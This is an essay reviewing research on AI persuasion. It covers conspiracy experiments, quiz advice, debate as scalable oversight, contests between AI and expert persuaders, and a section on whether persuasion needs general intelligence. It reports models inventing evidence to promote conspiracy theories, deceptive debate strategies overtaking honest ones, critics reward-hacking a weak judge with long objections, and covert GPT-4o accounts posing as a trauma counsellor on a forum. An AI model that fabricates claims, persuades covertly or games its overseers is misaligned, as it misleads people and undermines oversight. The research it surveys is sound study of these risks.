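Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with a total of 3,996 American adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Those who answered between 25 and 75 then talked to a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

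In every experiment except the third, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence.

| Experiment and model | Rise in belief when the model argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| 2: ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| 3: GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
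| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| 4: Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When the models were free to lie, the truth had no consistent advantage. In the first experiment, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 point in favour of the truth to 4 points in favour of the conspiracy theory. There was no control group, but earlier studies of this kind found almost no change in people who talked to a model about something else.

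People in the first two experiments rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and richer in new information than the arguments against them. But in the paper's combined analysis of all four experiments, the model that argued against the theories received higher ratings, so it is unclear which side people found more impressive.

Making more false claims did not clearly make models more persuasive. When arguing for conspiracy theories in the fourth experiment, Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 41% of the time, yet Claude raised belief more. The two models differ in many other ways, which could explain this result. But in the first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations arguing for a theory raised belief by about 11 points, so mostly true claims can evidently mislead people.

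### Where the truth did better

Averages may not show differences in how many people change their minds completely. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Part of this difference may come from the scale. The average starting belief was 55, so more people had room to fall 40 points than to rise 40.

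Corrections also worked. After the model had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have lied to them, and a second model went through its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth, people who had heard arguments against their theory also had a corrective conversation, and their new doubts remained afterward. The experiment shows that such beliefs can be reversed, but it doesn't show that they usually will be, because few people who meet a conspiracy theory online get a correction this prompt or thorough.

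Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made the biggest difference. It cut the share of clearly false claims in the model's arguments for conspiracy theories from 22.8% to 5.9%, and reduced the overall effect on belief by nearly two thirds. GPT-4o remained about as good at arguing against the theories. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for a theory, it didn't, and those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of what it had been without the instruction. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall reduction mainly to the conversations where GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory, but by their own figures about half of it came from weaker arguments.

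GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had been given a similar instruction. It argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was instructed to, and those conversations lowered belief in the theory by 14 points on average. This is an encouraging sign of what developers can achieve, but it isn't evidence that the truth is easier to argue for, because GPT-5.2 mostly didn't argue the other side.

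In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After arguments against the theory, the proportion of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Arguments in favour had much less effect. Even with Claude and Grok, the proportion willing to post in favour rose by less than 9 points, which was not statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong can damage their reputation. But nobody posted anything, and people's stated willingness to share only roughly predicts what they do.

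### Right and wrong advice in a quiz

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. They earned more for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader was told to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. Human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker picked the answer they had argued for.

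| Persuader | Correct answers when arguing for the right answer | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was better than the paid persuaders at both helping and misleading people. Its right advice corrected about 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong (12.2 ÷ 29.8), while its wrong advice spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right (15.1 ÷ 70.2). Wrong advice still changed overall accuracy slightly more, lowering it by 15.1 points, while right advice raised it by 12.2. This is because people working alone got only about 30% of the questions wrong, so right advice had less room to help.

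By that measure, the truth had an advantage of nearly two to one. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the same calculation gives 34% and 23%. The arguments for right answers weren't necessarily better, because people are harder to talk out of an answer they know than out of a guess.

Wrong advice also worked less well as the quiz went on. Claude's success rate fell by about 1.6 points with each question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. After people had stayed confident in a correct answer that Claude argued against, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. This may be because these people knew more than others, but the same comparison for human persuaders showed no significant drop. These analyses, which Liu and colleagues had not planned in advance, suggest that a model that often misleads people will lose some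 of its influence if people can catch some of its errors.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A model can defend a wrong answer without intending to mislead anyone, as when a student asks it to explain an answer that happens to be wrong. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues had models argue for the second-best answer to each of 500 common-sense questions. People rated how convincing the wrong answer was on a five-point scale, before and after reading the explanation. Their average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, but by only 0.06 with Claude's and 0.10 with ChatGPT's.

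Many of these answers were barely wrong. One question asked what the government sometimes has too much of, and ChatGPT argued for "trouble" when the official answer was "control". The study also didn't test explanations of the right answers, so it can't show whether those would have been more convincing.

Another of the researchers' tasks gives better evidence that the truth is easier to argue for. It used pairs of sentences in which the first plainly implied the second. In one pair, the first said that two boys were throwing pebbles into a body of water, and the second said that pebbles were being thrown into it by two boys. Neither people nor models could write a reasonably logical argument that the two sentences contradicted each other, so the researchers had the models argue only that the first left open whether the second was true. Even a skilled arguer may struggle to defend an answer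 that is obviously wrong when the reader can see why.

Most decisions are less clear-cut. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people judge either whether students had passed a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw a table of facts about each person and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some got no explanation of the prediction, while others got a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one.

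The explanations made no significant difference to how often people were right. They made people follow GPT-4o more often, whether it was right or wrong, so the benefits and harms largely cancelled out. An exploratory analysis suggests that the more persuasive explanations may have made it harder to tell good predictions from bad ones. Participants could check an explanation against the table, but they couldn't be sure from facts such as a student's study time whether that student had passed.

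### Adding an opponent

So far, each person has heard only one side. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. They hoped each system would expose the other's errors, so the judge would reach the truth.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the truth is easier to argue for, using questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. In the debates, two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. For comparison, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions. The models tested, such as GPT-4-Turbo, are now old.

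| What the judge had to go on | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| Two models arguing for different answers | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by best-of-n selection, in which another model chose the arguments most likely to convince the judge. As the models became more persuasive, the judge became more accurate in debates but less accurate when only one model argued.

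Some arithmetic explains how both can happen. If a single model defends the right and the wrong answer equally often, then

judge's accuracy = 50% + ½ × (success rate when right − success rate when wrong)

Suppose a model is right half the time, and convinces the judge 80% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then 65%. If training raises these rates to 95% and 85%, the model becomes more persuasive in both cases, but the judge's accuracy falls to 55%. If the model always convinced the judge, accuracy would be 50%.

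In a debate, both sides can't win. The researchers rated debaters with the Elo system, which is used in chess, and gave each one separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. In this system

P(the right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

where the gap is the rating for defending right answers minus the rating for defending wrong ones. A gap of 50 points gives 57%, and a gap of 200 gives 76%. Selection for persuasiveness improved both ratings, but improved the defence of right answers more. This was an experimental result and not a consequence of the formula. If selection had helped the defence of wrong answers more, debate would have become less accurate.

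The side defending the right answer probably gained more because it could quote the story. A program checked each quotation and marked those that matched the text, and the judges were told to trust only the marked ones. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was correct. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the model defending the right one had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations.

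A single adviser can leave out quotations that hurt its case, and the judge may not know to ask for them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that an earlier study by Michael and colleagues found the same problem with human advisers, who often caused errors by obscuring relevant evidence.

### When there is no text to quote

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, with AI judges. On every task, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned an answer to defend. But when the debaters were more capable than the judge and had no text hidden from it, the judge did little or no better with debate than when answering alone.

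Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the single adviser is also a weak baseline, because it argues for a wrong answer half the time and real chatbots don't. When they let the adviser choose its own answer, the judge was equally convinced by right and wrong choices. In a debate, the judge was much better at spotting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

Results are more promising for human judges in debates without a hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who read debates about disputed factual claims were right 70.1% of the time. AI judges given human-like personas were right up to 78.5% of the time.

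Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the group with a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started lower, and one group had only about 90 people and the other 80. The 9-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

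Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Letting judges talk to each other afterwards didn't reliably help either. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Copies of one model may share weaknesses, so a bad argument that convinces one is likely to convince the others.

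### Selecting and training debaters

If winning debates requires good reasoning, a developer might be able to select for persuasion when correct answers are scarce. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared this with selecting directly for truth, using questions about stories the judge couldn't read. They left the models unchanged and evolved short instructions for debaters, such as using logical deduction, flattering the opponent or lying. In each of 20 generations, they dropped the worse half of the instructions and had a model write variations on the rest.

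One version kept instructions that won debates, whichever answer they were used to defend. The other kept instructions that, used in pairs, helped the judge find the right answer. The researchers then measured how much less accurate the judge was on new questions than on those used for selection.

Selecting for persuasion gave a smaller gap in five sixths of the conditions, by up to 13.94 points. With a 32-billion-parameter model and 100 questions, selecting for truth gave the smaller gap, by 1.61 points. A smaller gap doesn't always mean more correct answers. Selecting for truth often gave higher accuracy on the original questions, while selecting for persuasion often gave equal or higher accuracy on new ones. Some sets had only three questions, and instructions that happen to suit three questions may not suit others. So the study is good evidence that winning debates can be a useful signal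 when few answers are known, but weak evidence that it beats training on many known answers.

In one run of the same study, instructions based on rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues advise against selecting for persuasion alone.

A developer can also train the model itself through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker Gemini model that never saw the correct answers. In one version, the model earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution. In the other, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution.

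Without the critic, the solutions' accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the small difference in peaks, because a developer who doesn't know the answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

The critic helped only under a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

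### When persuasion and truth go together

The best-supported way to make persuasion favor the truth is to combine an opponent with evidence that the judge can check. This worked for both human and AI judges in the story debates, and Kenton's team found the same advantage in 2024 on other tasks with a hidden text. An opponent alone is less reliable. It seems to help people somewhat, but it can help or harm AI judges, and a critic can persuade a judge to reject a correct answer as well as a wrong one.

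An accuracy rule has strong support in one setting, conversations with GPT-4o about conspiracy theories. It requires a model that can tell which claims are true and a user who wants the model to follow the rule, which a propagandist would not. The rule also does little to prevent a speaker from misleading people with selected true claims. An opponent is better placed to expose this by supplying what the speaker left out.

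Repeated interaction may also help, since quiz takers became harder to mislead with practice. That evidence is exploratory and comes from general-knowledge questions whose answers people often already knew. By contrast, someone who takes a chatbot's advice on pensions for years may never catch an error.

People in the large political experiments heard only the model's side. A developer could have a second model challenge each claim before people report their opinions, and reward the first model only for the change in opinion that remains. The debate experiments suggest this would favour accurate arguments, especially if both models had to cite sources that people could check.

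## How much general intelligence persuasion needs

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this might have some very strange outcomes. Fox News' *Artificial intelligence can minimize hackers' damage to critical infrastructure* noted that he did not elaborate.

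Both halves of Altman's prediction compare AI with people. A machine is superhuman at persuasion once it changes minds better than people do, which may not be very hard, since even professional campaigners rarely change many minds. Altman could therefore be right about the order even if persuasion takes a good deal of intelligence. Barnes had already argued for a stronger claim in 2021, that a machine can persuade people without being able to plan far ahead.

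### Short plans and long ones

According to *Risks from AI persuasion*, a model could learn to persuade people years before it learns long-term strategy. Persuasion is a much easier problem for reinforcement learning than acting in the world for months or years, because a conversation lasts minutes or hours, and the reward is delayed only a few days even if it depends on what the listener thinks later. The model can also start by imitating skilled persuaders, and the attitude a listener expresses shows early on whether an approach is likely to work.

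Barnes estimated the chance that each of three kinds of persuasive AI would become technically possible at least a year before AI could do long-term strategic planning. Barnes assumed about $100 million of effort on top of general progress, and counted each kind as possible only if it worked on about half of the people who tried it.

| Kind of AI | What counts as success | Barnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
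| Highly competent persuader | People who know it may be lying talk to it for as long as they like, then trust it above other sources for at least a few days | 15% |
| Companion | After some months, people have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | People turn to it for advice they can't check and let it filter their news | 30% |

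Barnes called these numbers "very made-up". They are all below 50%, so Barnes thought that each kind would probably not arrive in time. Barnes pointed to people's evolved resistance to manipulation, and to faked photographs, which have existed for a long time without doing much harm. Persuasive AI might also arrive only shortly before AI that can plan, and persuasion would then soon be one of many worries. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Altman guessed that AI would mostly run one of OpenAI's divisions within a few years.

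The argument about planning is convincing for single conversations. It also applies to the companion and the assistant, which need months to gain influence but don't have to plan those months. A barman who is good company every evening will gain regulars without a strategy. Building a political movement is different, because the organisers have to choose each step with later ones in mind.

### Whether a persuader has to understand the other person

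On the opposing view, strong persuasion takes broad knowledge, an understanding of other people's minds and long planning. A good union negotiator knows the company's accounts, guesses what the managers fear most, and saves a concession for the last week of talks. Evolution may also have made people good at persuasion but not at mathematics, since people have been persuading one another for as long as they have had language and few of our ancestors needed to prove theorems. If so, machines should overtake people in mathematics first.

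*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to test whether a persuader needs to understand the other person. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A out of three. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI and the speed of its development, so there are nine effects. The persuader knows all nine, but the target knows only five and at first prefers proposal C. Learning two of the four missing facts would make the target switch to A, but learning all four would make it choose B, so a persuader who reveals everything loses.

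In the first experiment, the target was a program that changed its choice only when new facts justified the change. It answered questions truthfully but gave no information unprompted. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well when it was given the program's information and preferences, but no better than chance when it had to ask for them. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases.

People then took the program's place, first playing a role with assigned values and later acting on their own. o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders with these targets, but the difference was statistically significant only when o3 could see what the target knew and wanted. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded through rhetoric, which had no effect on the program.

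So a model can be good at persuading people without being able to plan around what someone else knows. This fits the earlier experiments in which tailoring arguments to the listener added little. But o3 dates from 2025, and newer models may play the game better. Such planning might still make a good persuader better.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, describes four experiments that compared AI with people of proven persuasive skill. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The models were OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

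The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions and again used a 100-point agreement scale. The written conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The models were instructed to argue using information, and they moved people about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
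|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers among 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research, on issues they had chosen | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues, and typically 10,000 conversations over a career | 6.9 | 5.9 |

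The experts had good reason to try hard, since the best persuader in each skilled group won £1,000 and the canvassers earned £140 an hour. Among listeners who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

In the fourth experiment, which used real money, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but the ratio is uncertain because the 95% interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Linch adds in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Forethought, 2026) that people who give away pennies from a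 bonus may behave differently when they make real donations.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the team surveyed people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Claude's advantage in raising money was also no longer detectable.

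### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The AI might have won because it argued better or because it wrote more. To find out which, the team first tried to make the humans more persuasive. Forty-three of the debaters returned to spend eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's view, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

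The team also limited some of the AI's replies to roughly the length and speed of a debater's.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | – |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters tied. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

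This is good evidence that AI's lead over the best humans depends on how much it can write in the time available. When restricted to human writing speed, the models argued about as well as elite debaters who had prepared for about 16 hours. Writing more doesn't explain AI's lead over ordinary people, because the restricted AI still moved listeners nearly 10 points, about twice as far as members of the public did.

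Hackenburg and Wagner's team thinks volume matters because it lets the AI include more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

But the number of claims can't easily explain the tie. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of four or five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and still didn't win. The debaters must have persuaded people more with each claim, or persuaded them in some other way.

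A November 2026 experiment on conspiracy beliefs also raises doubts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model that had to keep its replies short wrote about half as many words and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2, but was no less persuasive. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, the results for the restricted AI suggest that this cut should have cost

4.2 × ln(26.2 ÷ 17.7) ÷ ln(37 ÷ 12) = 1.5 points

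A loss that large is at the edge of the experiment's 95% interval. The model did become much less persuasive when it had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Facts matter, but beyond a certain number, choosing the right ones may matter more than adding others.

Slowing the AI down may also have changed how listeners behaved. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI were persuaded more, because they thought it couldn't change its mind and so argued back less. In the contests with experts, a 294-word reply that arrived in under a second strongly hinted that the writer was a machine. Listeners rated the restricted AI 7.5 points higher for seeming human, so they may have resisted it more. However, the restriction also lowered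 their ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were by about 12 points each, which favours the explanation based on information.

### Whether fast recall counts as intelligence

Recalling the right fact in an argument takes intelligence as well as speed. Suppose someone argues for a tax on sugary drinks, and the listener replies that it would hurt poor families. A search engine could find plenty of pages about sugar taxes, but the persuader has to see that the objection is about fairness, find a fact that answers it, and explain why it does. That takes a good command of language and some understanding of taxes, health and family budgets. The next listener may want to discuss something else, such as rail fares, so the persuader needs to understand many subjects.

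If general intelligence means broad competence across unrelated tasks, including planning over long periods, a model that can persuade people has much of the breadth but needs little of the planning. Speed is less relevant to general intelligence. The model replies faster than any person could in a conversation, but a debater with a few hours for each reply could write everything it writes in a second.

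Persuasion may also require only a modest breadth of ability by current standards. After training for persuasion, an 8-billion-parameter model was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and in single messages the gains from larger models soon diminish. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven leading models still differed in persuasiveness, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. These differences might equally reflect general ability or how each company trains its models to write.

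Recall also seems to matter less when the aim is to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but conversations full of information, which work best for changing opinions, were less effective at producing action. In the donation experiment, Claude was told to explain what a gift would achieve, a much more specific task than supplying facts.

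### When nobody has agreed to listen

Everyone in these contests had agreed to talk. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller between receiving a message and accepting it. Roughly,

average change of opinion = share of people who receive the message × average change among those people

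Everyone in a laboratory experiment engages with the chatbot, but a campaign has to get people to reply. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of whom replied. Even if the chatbot had moved each person who replied by 13 points, the average effect across all the voters it texted would have been about 0.2 points.

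In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use by assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation.

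The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

The effect may have been small because the subject rarely came up. If it came up for only a tenth of the users, and the chatbot moved each of them as far as an open conversation would have, the average would be 0.036, almost exactly the result. Or the subject may have come up often, but arguments that had to stay hidden were weak. The design also prevented the chatbot from steering the conversation to the right subject, a skill that human lobbyists depend on.

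Tadepalli calls the laboratory experiments "easy-mode persuasion" and finds almost no sign of AI persuasion elsewhere. Midterm campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence campaigns that used its models covered five campaigns, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

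These examples are weaker evidence than Kalla's experiment. Advertisements made with AI, like other advertisements, can't answer objections. Polling errors have many causes, and the foreign campaigns in that report used models from 2024 or earlier. People are also less likely to notice covert persuasion when it works. The low response to text messages is stronger evidence than the others, because those chatbots could hold a conversation and hardly anyone wanted one.

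Linch reaches a similar conclusion using a much broader definition of persuasion. Tadepalli considers only AI that communicates information and opinions directly, while Linch also includes building relationships, attracting attention, shaping what people want, inventing ideologies and deceiving people. Linch estimates that in September 2026, AI's skill at persuasion in this broader sense was between that of the median person and the median professional.

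The estimate relies more on a general impression of AI's influence than on experiments, as Linch acknowledges, and one of the article's examples is evidence against it. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the accounts did better than about 98% of human users. Some used invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor. The forum's users hadn't signed up for an experiment, so the setting was closer to real life, but people go to that forum looking for arguments.

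A chatbot can be very persuasive and still have little influence if few people pay attention to it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting people's attention is harder. Simon reports that, once the cost of reaching voters is included, AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This saving is useful but not revolutionary. The evidence from outside the laboratory shows how much a persuasive chatbot can achieve at present, but not whether a more intelligent one would be better at getting people's attention.

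### Persuading people by finding them a good deal

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) gives a reason to think that a more intelligent AI would be more persuasive even if it never manipulated anyone. The easiest way to persuade people to do something is to show them that it is in their interests, which is easiest when it is true. A persuader therefore needs to find actions that benefit both sides, and a more intelligent AI could find more of them.

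Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became leader of the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. The post had little formal power, and both previous leaders had lost their seats. Johnson noticed that many senators sat on committees they didn't want, and treated all 203 committee seats as tradable. Senators got seats they valued more and owed him favors in return. He also arranged exchanges of votes, campaign money and help with local projects, and became very powerful although many senators disliked and distrusted him.

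The number of possible deals grows quickly with the number of people involved. The 96 senators of the time could form 4,560 pairs and 142,880 groups of three. Most groups would have had nothing to trade, but finding the ones that did took a good memory and a lot of searching. An AI could keep track of what millions of people want. Binder warns that each person might gain from a deal with the AI and still prefer that it did not become so powerful. A person who refused would lose the whole benefit and do almost nothing to stop everyone else from accepting.

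*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes the related argument that if a persuasive AI is usually right, it will be in people's interests to trust it, and the danger is that they won't notice or investigate when something is off. It contrasts this with the salesman people tend to imagine when they think of a persuasive AI.

Binder's argument shows that a very intelligent AI would be persuasive, but not that an AI has to be very intelligent to persuade people. Binder calls rational persuasion a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, so a less intelligent system might still be persuasive by other means, as o3 was with rhetoric. The argument is therefore compatible with Altman's prediction.

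It also applies better to some kinds of persuasion than others. Someone who changes their mind about rail ownership in a survey gains nothing from it, so there is no deal to find. That may be one reason knowing about the listener helped so little in the political experiments. Johnson's success also depended partly on his office, which gave him committee seats to offer. A chatbot has none, so it can only point out deals that already exist.

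### Whether learning to argue could teach a model to reason

Practice in persuasion might also produce intelligence. In 2011 Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed that human reasoning evolved mainly for argument, to find reasons that will convince other people and to judge the reasons they give. The more common view is that reasoning evolved to help individuals reach better conclusions by themselves.

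People are often bad at reasoning alone. They look for reasons that support what they already think and settle for weak ones. This would be a serious fault if reasoning were meant for private thinking, but it makes sense if reasoning is meant for persuading others. It does little harm as long as other people check the arguments, and people check others' arguments much more carefully than their own.

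A well-known puzzle illustrates the theory. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule, you need to turn over only A and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number would break it. About one in ten people working alone choose those two cards. In a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, about three quarters of small groups did. Someone in the group may propose the right answer and defend it, and the others can recognise a good argument they didn't think of.

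Jonathan Evans, a psychologist of reasoning, replied that reasoning is also for thinking through possibilities and their consequences. For example, a hunter working out where a herd will cross a river doesn't need to convince anyone. The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran accepted that reasoning may have begun as dialogue, but argued that its function is to help people decide what to do. The experiments don't settle this, because people could reason better in groups whichever purpose came first.

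If Mercier and Sperber are right, rewarding a model for persuasion might teach it to reason, since good reasoning wins arguments. Instructions that Reedi and colleagues selected for winning debates did often work well on new questions. But the theory depends on demanding listeners. Encouragingly, Costello and colleagues cite research in which strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones do. In the contests with experts, however, listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

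People may be better at noticing a bad inference than a false statistic, because they can check the inference without looking anything up. A model trained to persuade them might therefore learn to reason well from invented facts. The Old Bailey experiment is a warning, because training made its simulated prosecutors fabricate far more often and did not favour logical argument over fabrication.

The comparison with evolution has other limits. Our ancestors had to judge arguments as well as make them, and they lived with the results of bad group decisions. A model rewarded only for persuading gets no reward for judging arguments well. Language models have also learned much about reasoning from text and mathematical training before anyone trains them to persuade. If such a model reasons well afterwards, the persuasion training may have brought out an ability it already had, whereas Mercier and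 Sperber's theory is about how the ability arose.

### A narrow and a broad sense of persuasion

Altman's prediction has come true if persuading means only changing the stated opinion of a willing listener in one written conversation, at least against the experts that Hackenburg and Wagner's team recruited. The models that beat them were not superhuman at everything, and o3 beat human persuaders despite failing a test of planning around another mind. But persuasion did not come far ahead of every other skill. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, four months after the last of the contests ended. Every model that won had wide knowledge and fluent language, so the contests don't show that a machine without these could persuade as well.

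In a broad sense, persuasion includes getting people to listen, earning their trust and changing what they do, often while others argue against you. Experiments on conversation are a poor guide to this, and the evidence from campaigns and from Kalla's experiment suggests that AI's influence is still small. Binder's argument makes it plausible that skill at this kind of persuasion grows with general intelligence. But nobody has compared how well weaker and stronger models gain an audience over months, so the evidence for this link is mostly historical examples such as Johnson.

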